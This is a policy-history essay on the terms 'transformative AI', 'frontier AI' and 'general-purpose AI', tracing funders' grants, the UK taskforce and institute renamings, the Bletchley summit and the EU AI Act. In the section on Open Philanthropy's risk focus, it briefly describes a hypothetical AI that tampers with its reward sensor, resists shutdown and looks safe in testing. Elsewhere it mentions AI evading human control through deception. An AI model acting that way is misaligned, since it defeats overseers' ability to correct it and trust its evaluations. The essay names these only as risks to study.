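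In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone addressed the vagueness of Karnofsky's original comparison, pointing out that it was far from obvious how AI that took over many jobs or contributed to science would cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Other researchers had also loosened the term. One definition from 2018 required only that advanced AI "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which a much smaller change might satisfy.

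Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels, all of which involve change that is practically irreversible:

| Level | Extent of the change |
|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mostly one area of society, such as warfare |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, as with electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |

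Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that these distinctions would improve discussions among policymakers about the medium- and long-term effects of AI. Muehlhauser's experience gives this some support, since his readers were confusing changes of very different sizes. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did not test the scheme on policymakers. They also use "radically transformative" for what Open Philanthropy calls "transformative", so a reader who learned the term from one source would misread the other.

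### Where the money went

For nine years after Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy did not use it in the name of its AI programme, "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records that one of the programme's early grants, $500,000 in 2016, went to that institute, a small AI safety non-profit, despite the funder's strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a further $3.75 million over three years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

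Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the largest early grant, $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to set up the policy centre in Washington. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put the funder's total spending on AI by then at over $110 million, about half of which was this grant. None of these three recipients used the funder's term, "transformative AI", in its name, and OpenAI soon made AGI its official goal.

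By May 2024 Open Philanthropy had made over 240 grants worth more than $370 million through the programme. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The programme's current page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists more than 570 grants. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the programme has since absorbed part of the funder's work on training people to deal with global catastrophes, according to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, recently received a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

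The programme has mainly focused on two kinds of risk. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's companion post making the case for giving, called them misuse and accidents. Misuse includes terrorists or authoritarian governments using AI to develop extremely powerful technologies. Accidents include a system pursuing a goal in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a system trained with a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist being switched off so that nobody could undo the change. It might look safe in testing because it had not yet learned enough about the world to find this strategy.

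Karnofsky was less inclined to fund work on job losses and inequality. He expected them to develop gradually, which would give society time to respond. He also thought they would do less extreme damage and that other people were paying them somewhat more attention.

In October 2025 the funder added its own term to the programme's name, which became "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had thought the funder opposed AI, or even technology in general, because its grants were mostly about risk. The new name was meant to leave room for work on AI's benefits and to show what the funder supported. A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes that change instead to the organisation's increasing work with donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Its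 programmes became funds that outside donors could join.

### Did the term shape the grants?

The order of events suggests that the funder's priorities came before the term "transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* already named misuse and catastrophic accidents as the main dangers. Its examples were AI used as a weapon or for social control, and a very powerful system whose values conflict with humanity's interests. Karnofsky named the same two kinds of risk a year later, after introducing the new term. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, in which he explains how he came to take AI risk seriously, singles out the value alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people actually want.

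The term is also too broad to explain which risks received funding. AI that could take over most of the world's jobs would be transformative under Karnofsky's detailed definition, yet he gave job losses lower priority than misuse and accidents. He also thought the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. The funder's general tests for choosing causes (importance, neglect by others, and whether useful work was possible) explain these choices much better than the term does.

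The 2025 renaming is another check on whether the label affected grants, because the funder kept the same staff and most of the same donors' money. If the old name had held back certain kinds of grants, those should have become easier to get. But Coefficient Giving said that it was not leaving any area or changing how it evaluated grants, and that its open calls for proposals would stay the same. The description of the dangers also barely changed. Open Philanthropy had warned of misuse, accidents and drastic societal change. The current page still names all three and adds loss of control, which is close to what Karnofsky had described as an accident in 2016.

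The rise in technical safety grants is not good evidence that the new name had an effect either. The call for proposals behind much of the rise came out in early 2025, months before the renaming. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, attributes the growth to better AI models, which made safety experiments more practical and left money and talent as the main bottlenecks.

The programme has shown some signs of broadening since then. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on "global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI", with particular attention to poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes it as a call for research and policy work rather than new AI tools for health. Such work fits the new name better than the old one, which referred to "potential risks". But the funder had already supported work on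 AI's benefits under the old name, including the biochemist David Baker's use of AI to develop vaccines for diseases such as syphilis.

The term "transformative AI" most plausibly affected how much priority AI received. Karnofsky wrote that AI would still have been a focus area if transformative AI had no real chance of arriving within 20 years, but that he would have ranked it lower. A stricter definition could have led to a lower probability estimate, and perhaps less staff time for AI. But the survey he considered most useful asked about a narrower category, machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Its respondents also gave a 10% chance within 20 years. He distrusted the survey, but it suggests that he might have reached a similar conclusion with a narrower term.

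The name could matter more from now on, because donors can choose which fund to support. Someone put off by a fund about "risks" might give to one about "navigating" a transition. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, more than double the 2024 amount. That total covers all its causes, however, and most of the year passed before either new name was introduced.

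### Why economists took up the term and lawmakers did not

Grant funding probably helped the term "transformative AI" spread among researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* was an open-ended call for applications in fields from information security to the economics of AI. Applicants in all of these fields had a reason to learn the funder's vocabulary. A second funder has since adopted the term. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund for early-stage projects, most of which the funder expects to achieve little.

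The term also appealed to economists, who already study growth, wages and productivity. A definition based on those things lets them model the effects of AI without first settling what intelligence is. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda for "the economics of transformative AI".

Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, the term is nearly useless in a statute. A company needs to know whether a law covers its model before releasing it. It can calculate the model's training compute, a crude measure of danger, but nobody can confirm a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution until it is well under way. Even then, it would be hard to say whose model had caused the change, because it would also depend on thousands of other companies and on how people used their products. Cotra's definition would require a regulator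 to estimate how fast the world economy would grow if everyone who could profit from a model used it.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was not trying to write the term into law. Karnofsky thought that regulating the AI of the time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and he worried that publicity about the risks would lead to premature rules. The funder's view had changed by the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote their essay, which described a crucial role for governments in preventing catastrophe but remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They considered several proposals valuable, including California's SB 53, which places safety duties on large developers and applies the term "frontier" to their models.

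## Frontier AI in the British government and at the Bletchley summit

A research paper published on 6 July 2023 used the term "frontier AI", and nine weeks later, on 7 September, British ministers renamed their Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on the risks of frontier AI. Critics complained that the government had let the AI industry choose which dangers to discuss. The taskforce has since changed its name twice, so we can check whether its work changed each time.

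### Two definitions in one month

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post about the term's history, found "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, quite a few of them Chinese, where it meant cutting-edge research. The Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective "frontier" in much the same way. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, implied a later origin when he wrote shortly before it that OpenAI had coined the term.

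The term "frontier AI" became associated with danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety and global security. The paper's examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. The paper avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used it for a broader class of systems.

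Stilgoe had a point about the industry's involvement. Four of the 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and another had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Google DeepMind had two authors, and Microsoft and Cohere For AI had one each. The rest came from think tanks, universities and a law firm. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Among the people who had worked on "transformative AI", Whittlestone and Korinek were authors, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser gave feedback. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

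Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had these dangerous capabilities yet. They wrote "could" into the definition because many of the precautions they wanted, such as risk assessments before release, have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. But a regulator can't easily tell which models could turn out to be dangerous. As a first step, they suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art, and identifying those by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. They therefore defined frontier AI by its danger, but their practical test for it was close to "the newest and biggest models". They acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Schuett, a co-author, includes precision among his own requirements for legal definitions.

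Their definition also leaves out narrow systems, however dangerous. One research group had used a drug-discovery program to generate over 40,000 candidate poisons, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with such programs.

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, but the companies presumably meant the best models of the day and their immediate successors.

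The Forum's definition doesn't mention danger, although much of the group's planned work was on safety. The Forum also listed helping policymakers as an aim, and Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it perhaps the first true AI lobby.

An older model that is still dangerous therefore meets Anderljung and colleagues' definition but not the Forum's. The Forum's definition is closer to the dictionary meaning of "frontier". *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that judges in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so the difference could matter in court. American legislators have since written "frontier" into statutes.

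### How the word would sound in Washington

In 2023, some people were choosing carefully among these terms. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, posted that year on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, is a guide for people who talk to governments about extreme risks from AI. It was meant to help them find a term that fits the systems they have in mind and doesn't put their audience off.

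The guide notes that the word "frontier" generally seemed popular in Washington, at least among Democrats. President Kennedy had called his programme the "New Frontier", and a recent science funding bill was the "Endless Frontier Act". The word suggests discovery and innovation, which the guide assumes is partly why the companies chose it for their Forum. The guide also mentions drawbacks. One person associated the word with American expansion and colonialism, and because the industry seemed to have settled on the term, using it might make someone seem more sympathetic to the industry.

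The author thought other terms were worse. The author expected "superintelligence" to sound like science fiction to many people and to antagonise researchers who work on AI's present-day ethical problems. "Transformative AI" was jargon. "AGI" put many people off, and talking about it might encourage more companies to try to build it. One specialist quoted in the guide disliked such terms because they suggest a single identifiable threshold at which AI becomes catastrophically risky.

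This is good evidence that people who worried about catastrophe considered how their words would sound to officials, but weaker evidence about why the British government chose "frontier". The guide cites both Anderljung and colleagues' paper and the Forum, so it came too late to influence either, and nothing in it shows that British officials read it. The author's default was the plainer term "advanced AI". The author recommended "frontier AI" only for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, and warned that models behind the frontier could also be dangerous and would be available to many more people.

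### From growth to risk

The British body has had four names:

| Name | From | Stated job | Risks that officials named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Build British capability and spread the use of safe, reliable models | Few specific risks |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | Evaluate risk at the frontier of AI | Cyberattacks and threats to biosecurity |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Test advanced AI, do safety research and share information | Misuse, harms to society (including bias), weak safeguards, loss of control |
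| AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Study serious risks with security implications | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control |

The UK government's taskforce on foundation models began mainly as a project for economic growth. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the press release that announced its funding on 24 April 2023, ministers said they wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models and to use them widely. The £100 million was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers also said that Britain should set a global standard for safety, but they mostly presented safety as the reliability that businesses and the public would need before they trusted the technology enough to adopt it. The press release doesn't mention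 weapons or loss of control.

The emphasis changed in June, when the body was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. The budget remained £100 million.

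In a 2023 article, Hogarth had already described AI risk in much more dramatic language, using the term "God-like AI" for a superintelligent computer that learns on its own and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a set of proposals written for the summit, quotes the article with approval. The Effective Altruism Forum guide expresses more doubt about the phrase. Its author thought that people would grasp it easily, but that it might also tempt some of them to build such a powerful AI for their own side.

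Hogarth's first progress report as chair, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 7 September, was much more sober. It warned that AI that writes software almost as well as humans could increase cyber threats, and AI that is better at modelling biology could increase biological ones. It then announced the taskforce's new name, "given these potentially significant frontier risks". Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could seriously threaten public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

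The government almost certainly took the term's meaning from Anderljung and colleagues. Making Science Public shows that the government's September definition closely matched one that Anderljung, Schuett and Robert Trager had published in a July blog post about the paper.

Most of the change in the taskforce's work came before it was renamed. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and only one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had a team with over 50 years of combined experience. It announced its advisers and partners on the same day as the new name, so it must have recruited them under the old one. They included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can copy themselves and operate without human help. The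 taskforce also kept its original work on adoption after the renaming, because ministers still expected it to find uses for frontier models in the public sector.

The people who wrote the paper may have mattered more than the term. Divya Siddarth, one of its authors, joined the taskforce on secondment to help develop tests of AI's social effects. Jade Leung, one of the OpenAI authors, later played a leading role in establishing the institute that replaced the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She and Siddarth would presumably have been just as concerned about dangerous capabilities if the paper had used the term "advanced AI" instead.

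### Which risks Bletchley put first

In September, the government published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need for action. The others covered international cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research and the use of AI for good. Ministers told Parliament that the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse. They gave the example of easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity.

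The agenda for the first day, 1 November, followed this plan. Of the four discussions about risk, one was about the misuse of frontier AI, one about unpredictable leaps in its abilities and one about losing control of it. The fourth, about the integration of frontier AI into society, grouped together elections, bias, crime and global inequality.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed that day, has a similar balance. An early passage lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other concerns, all of which it calls critically important. The declaration is more specific about the "particular" risks of frontier AI. It expresses special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns of serious or even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or not. The programme of cooperation that follows is about these frontier risks.

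The declaration's definition of the frontier combines the two senses. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which is close to the Forum's sense. It also covers narrow AI with harmful capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out. Diplomats could evidently agree to discuss "the frontier" without defining it precisely.

People who feared extinction did not get everything they wanted from the summit either. Miotti wanted governments to ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, except in a single international laboratory. Miotti would have called the outcome "adequate" if everyone at the summit had at least acknowledged that continued frontier development could cause human extinction and agreed in principle to limit it. The declaration doesn't mention extinction and sets no limits on development.

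The summit's practical results mostly concerned testing and evidence. Leaders and companies agreed to work together on safety testing, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as Britain's contribution to that effort. Countries also agreed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science of advanced AI.

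### The objection and the reply

Critics objected to who had chosen the summit's subject and to what it left out. Stilgoe made both complaints, writing that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". On the eve of the summit he took part in a fringe event about AI's effects on areas including policing, borders, workers' rights, education and the climate. The Institute for the Future of Work held an event on how AI was already changing people's jobs, and contrasted this with the summit's focus on "god-like" frontier AI.

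Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, said there was no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed to systems already in use in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance, many of which researchers had found to be inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) went further than most critics and called for people to reject the term "frontier AI".

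Sharkey's examples show how the definition could affect which harms get attention. A program that scores job interviews is usually a narrow tool, far less capable than the most advanced AI, so it would fall outside Anderljung and colleagues' definition and the Forum's, however many people it treated unfairly. A summit on "AI" or "automated decisions" would have had to include such programs, or at least explain why it didn't.

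The organisers could reply that they had not meant the summit to cover everything. The same statement to Parliament said that the summit would build on existing work at the United Nations, the OECD and the G7. It also described a new government unit for monitoring AI risks of all kinds, and the work of regulators in fields such as medicine and nuclear power. Anderljung and colleagues had written that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy. In her foreword to the new institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, conceded that some of the risks were already harming people and that others were contentious. She then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", although the guide's author had been trying to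 spare officials the association with science fiction.

This reply is partly reasonable. A two-day meeting has to leave things out, and governments probably needed to discuss biological weapons together more than recruitment software, which each country can regulate for itself. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about priorities. The £100 million, the prime minister's attention and the new researchers all went to frontier AI. Other programmes existed, but that doesn't show that they received anything comparable.

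A risk can also be worth studying before it has happened. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that responds to this kind of criticism, defends looking ahead as long as people consider only futures they can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Cyberattacks easily meet that condition, because AI systems were already helping people write and debug code in 2023, but it is harder to argue that God-like AI does.

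### What the institute has studied since

The AI Safety Institute's founding paper suggests that the frontier agenda did not simply crowd out present harms. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set four priorities for the institute's tests: misuse, societal impacts, the weakness of existing safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy, psychological harm, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. This list was broader than the one in the taskforce's progress report two months earlier, but it still applied only to advanced AI, so most of Sharkey's examples remained outside it.

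The government's decision to separate the taskforce's two jobs explains the change in its work at this point better than the new name does. Safety research went to the institute, while the work on public-sector uses and British capability stayed in the department, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Officials could have made the same split and kept "frontier" in the name. Hogarth stayed on as chair.

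In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name again and explicitly narrowed its scope. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department were addressing. Kyle also gave it a new team to study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The institute's agenda still included the possibility that models could cause harm without a malicious user.

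Kyle and Hogarth played down the change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hogarth's account fits the Frontier AI Taskforce, but it is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of 2023, which listed bias and discrimination among the institute's first priorities. Both men could be right about the work if the institute had never done much on bias in practice, but the government had still removed the subject from the institute's remit.

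Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute objected to the growing links with defence in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own and could endanger the national security agencies that use them.

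The word "security" probably made it easier to explain why bias was no longer included, since few people think of a biased chatbot as a security problem. But Kyle announced the new name and scope together, and in his letter he presented the name as describing a focus he had already chosen. The word "frontier" is even less likely to have caused the removal of bias, because it had been dropped from the body's name fifteen months earlier and bias had stayed in the remit throughout that time.

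The AI Security Institute says it now has £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the research featured on its website included a study of cyber capabilities and a large set of experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion is partly a present concern, and the institute's 2023 founding paper listed it under both misuse and societal impacts. Neither study is about discrimination or working conditions. The featured projects fit the remit that Kyle described, though they are not a full record of the institute's research.

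The critics were largely right about what would be left out. Tools like Sharkey's interview software were not a priority under any of the four names, and bias in advanced models was a priority for only fifteen months. Stilgoe's phrase "mostly imaginary" now looks less accurate, at least for cyberattacks, where the institute can measure how quickly dangerous abilities spread. It tested leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that recent ones matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Rules that covered only the most advanced current models would not cover these open models, which are also much harder to withdraw.

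The institute can report such findings but can't act on them. Its founding paper said that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

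## General-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can fine companies that develop the most advanced models under the AI Act, a law passed in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute can only report what it finds. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "AGI" or "frontier AI", and places extra duties on developers of those "with systemic risk". The comparison with Britain is useful because, if the word "frontier" led British officials to focus on catastrophic risks, a regulator that chose a different word might have focused on other risks.

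### A draft organised by use

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, required some transparency for others such as chatbots, and placed few requirements on the rest. A system's category depended largely on its "intended purpose", a term that is also in the final law. It means the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

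A large language model doesn't fit this scheme, because its developer intends it for almost anything. If a small company had used one to build a program that ranks job applicants, the company would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on data and testing, although only the model's developer knew how it had been trained. The developer might have had no duties, because it had never offered a recruitment tool.

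### Two terms for two parts of the supply chain

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to fill this gap first. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the law's progress, records that the Council's common position of December 2022 added provisions on "general purpose AI", meaning systems usable for many purposes. Its definition was broad enough to include ordinary software for recognising images or speech. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Czech government, which was chairing the Council's talks, had proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The Council left the details to later rules from the Commission. Open Future notes that these provisions had not changed since a Czech compromise in late September, two months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot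 can't have prompted them.

The European Parliament preferred "foundation model", a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021. Its version of the law, from June 2023, gave developers of such models several duties regardless of risk category. The Council's term referred to a usable system, but the Parliament's referred to the model underneath, so these duties would have applied before anyone had decided what to build with the model. They would have covered GPT-4 and many smaller models, but not a program that only recognised faces.

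In October 2023 negotiators seemed close to agreeing on two tiers. Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that several states, including France and Germany, opposed this. According to Table.Media, France wanted "regulated self-regulation", and Germany and Italy supported it in an informal paper. They objected to binding rules, and would presumably have done so whatever the models were called.

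Spain proposed a compromise on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The Spanish negotiators wrote that the two approaches focused on different parts of the supply chain but seemed to share the same concerns. They merged the approaches into rules for "general-purpose AI models", a term they said would keep the law "technology-neutral". The term "frontier AI" was also available, since the EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration four weeks earlier. The negotiators compared only the two terms already in the drafts, so their explanation is not evidence that anyone considered and rejected "frontier AI".

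The negotiators reached a deal in December. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe wrote that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The deal kept most of the Parliament's policy but dropped its term "foundation models". The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that the law covers these models under the name "general-purpose AI".

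### A frontier tier without the word

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the final definitions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines with a rough test. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares this test with an earlier working paper, which had suggested a threshold of 10^22.

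The AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier models in almost the same way. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. In addition, it must either have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Spain's November draft had named national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights.

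Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. Spain had proposed 10^26, the figure that American rules also use. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the final guidelines, estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

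The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in an annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Spain's draft had also presumed a significant market impact once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but in the final law that number is only one of the criteria.

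This power makes the threshold harder to evade than the American limits on computer exports were. If a developer trained a dangerous model with less computation, the Commission could still designate the model. But it can't designate a narrow program, such as a drug-discovery tool that can also design poisons. The annex mentions models that handle biological sequences, but only as a factor in judging general-purpose models.

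The Commission can also change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, but the direction isn't obvious. The Commission has said it wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests raising it as training runs grow. But better algorithms let developers get the same dangerous capabilities with less computing, which suggests lowering it. The Act doesn't use the word "frontier", but it has the same difficulty as that term, which can mean either newest or most dangerous.

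### The same four dangers

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to assess systemic risk, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice for that purpose after consulting nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and others. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, the Washington policy centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The table compares these risks with the dangers named by the British institute and in the paper that popularised "frontier AI".

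| Danger | EU Code of Practice (2025) | *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | AI Security Institute (since 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Disinformation tailored to each reader | Not among the main risks officials named, but the institute studies persuasion |

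All four of the Code's risks correspond to examples in the 2023 paper. This is good evidence that a regulator can list the dangers associated with "frontier" AI without using the word "frontier".

The two lists are not independent, though. Markus Anderljung, the 2023 paper's lead author, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired another, and he also led the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. Both now sit on the European Commission's scientific panel. Some people who had worked on the paper also later worked for the British government. The simplest explanation for the agreement is that a fairly small group of specialists advised both governments and had the same concerns whichever term was used. The comparison can't rule out that the term "frontier AI" helped that group form a common agenda in 2023, which the EU then borrowed.

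Developers and their advisers now freely mix the EU's terms with "frontier AI". METR, the testing organisation formerly known as ARC Evals, published a sample safety framework for a hypothetical "frontier AI developer". It drew mainly on a draft of the EU Code and partly on companies' existing frontier policies, and it organised the risks under the Code's four headings. A later version, METR (2025), is about "systemic risks" from "frontier AI models".

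The European list goes further in one respect, because signatories must also look for risks beyond the four fixed ones, including risks to fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. Britain, by contrast, had removed bias from its institute's remit in 2025.

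The term "general-purpose" probably does not explain this difference. The legal definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, which were already a central concern of the 2021 draft, when it had no rules for general models. A European law on "frontier AI" would probably have mentioned them too. The Code also gives them less weight than the four fixed risks, because a company only has to act on a risk to fundamental rights after finding it in its own model.

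### Duties for models behind the frontier

The broader category of general-purpose AI had more effect on the duties unrelated to catastrophe. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

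A model trained with 10^24 operations is therefore subject to these rules, though it used less than a tenth of the computing that triggers the systemic-risk presumption. This breadth is why Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI", but it suits these duties well. A law that covered only frontier models would have done little for a novelist whose books were used to train a less capable model, though the complaint is the same. It would also have done little for the small company with the recruitment program, which needs to know how its model behaves and may well have chosen a cheap one.

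This is the clearest effect of the EU's choice, and it comes from the law's scope rather than from any change in how officials thought. A law with the same definition would have had the same effect if it had used the term "foundation models" or "frontier models", although "frontier models" would have been a misleading name for so broad a category.

The Act also covers a concern raised by critics of the Bletchley summit such as Noel Sharkey, who wanted governments to deal with unfair software for screening job applicants. Its original, use-based part classifies such software as high-risk. But an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, while the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. For now, European regulators can question a laboratory about loss of control but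 can't enforce the high-risk requirements against the maker of biased screening software. The critics' complaint about priorities therefore partly applies to the EU too, although its law never used the word they objected to.

### Enforcement since August 2026

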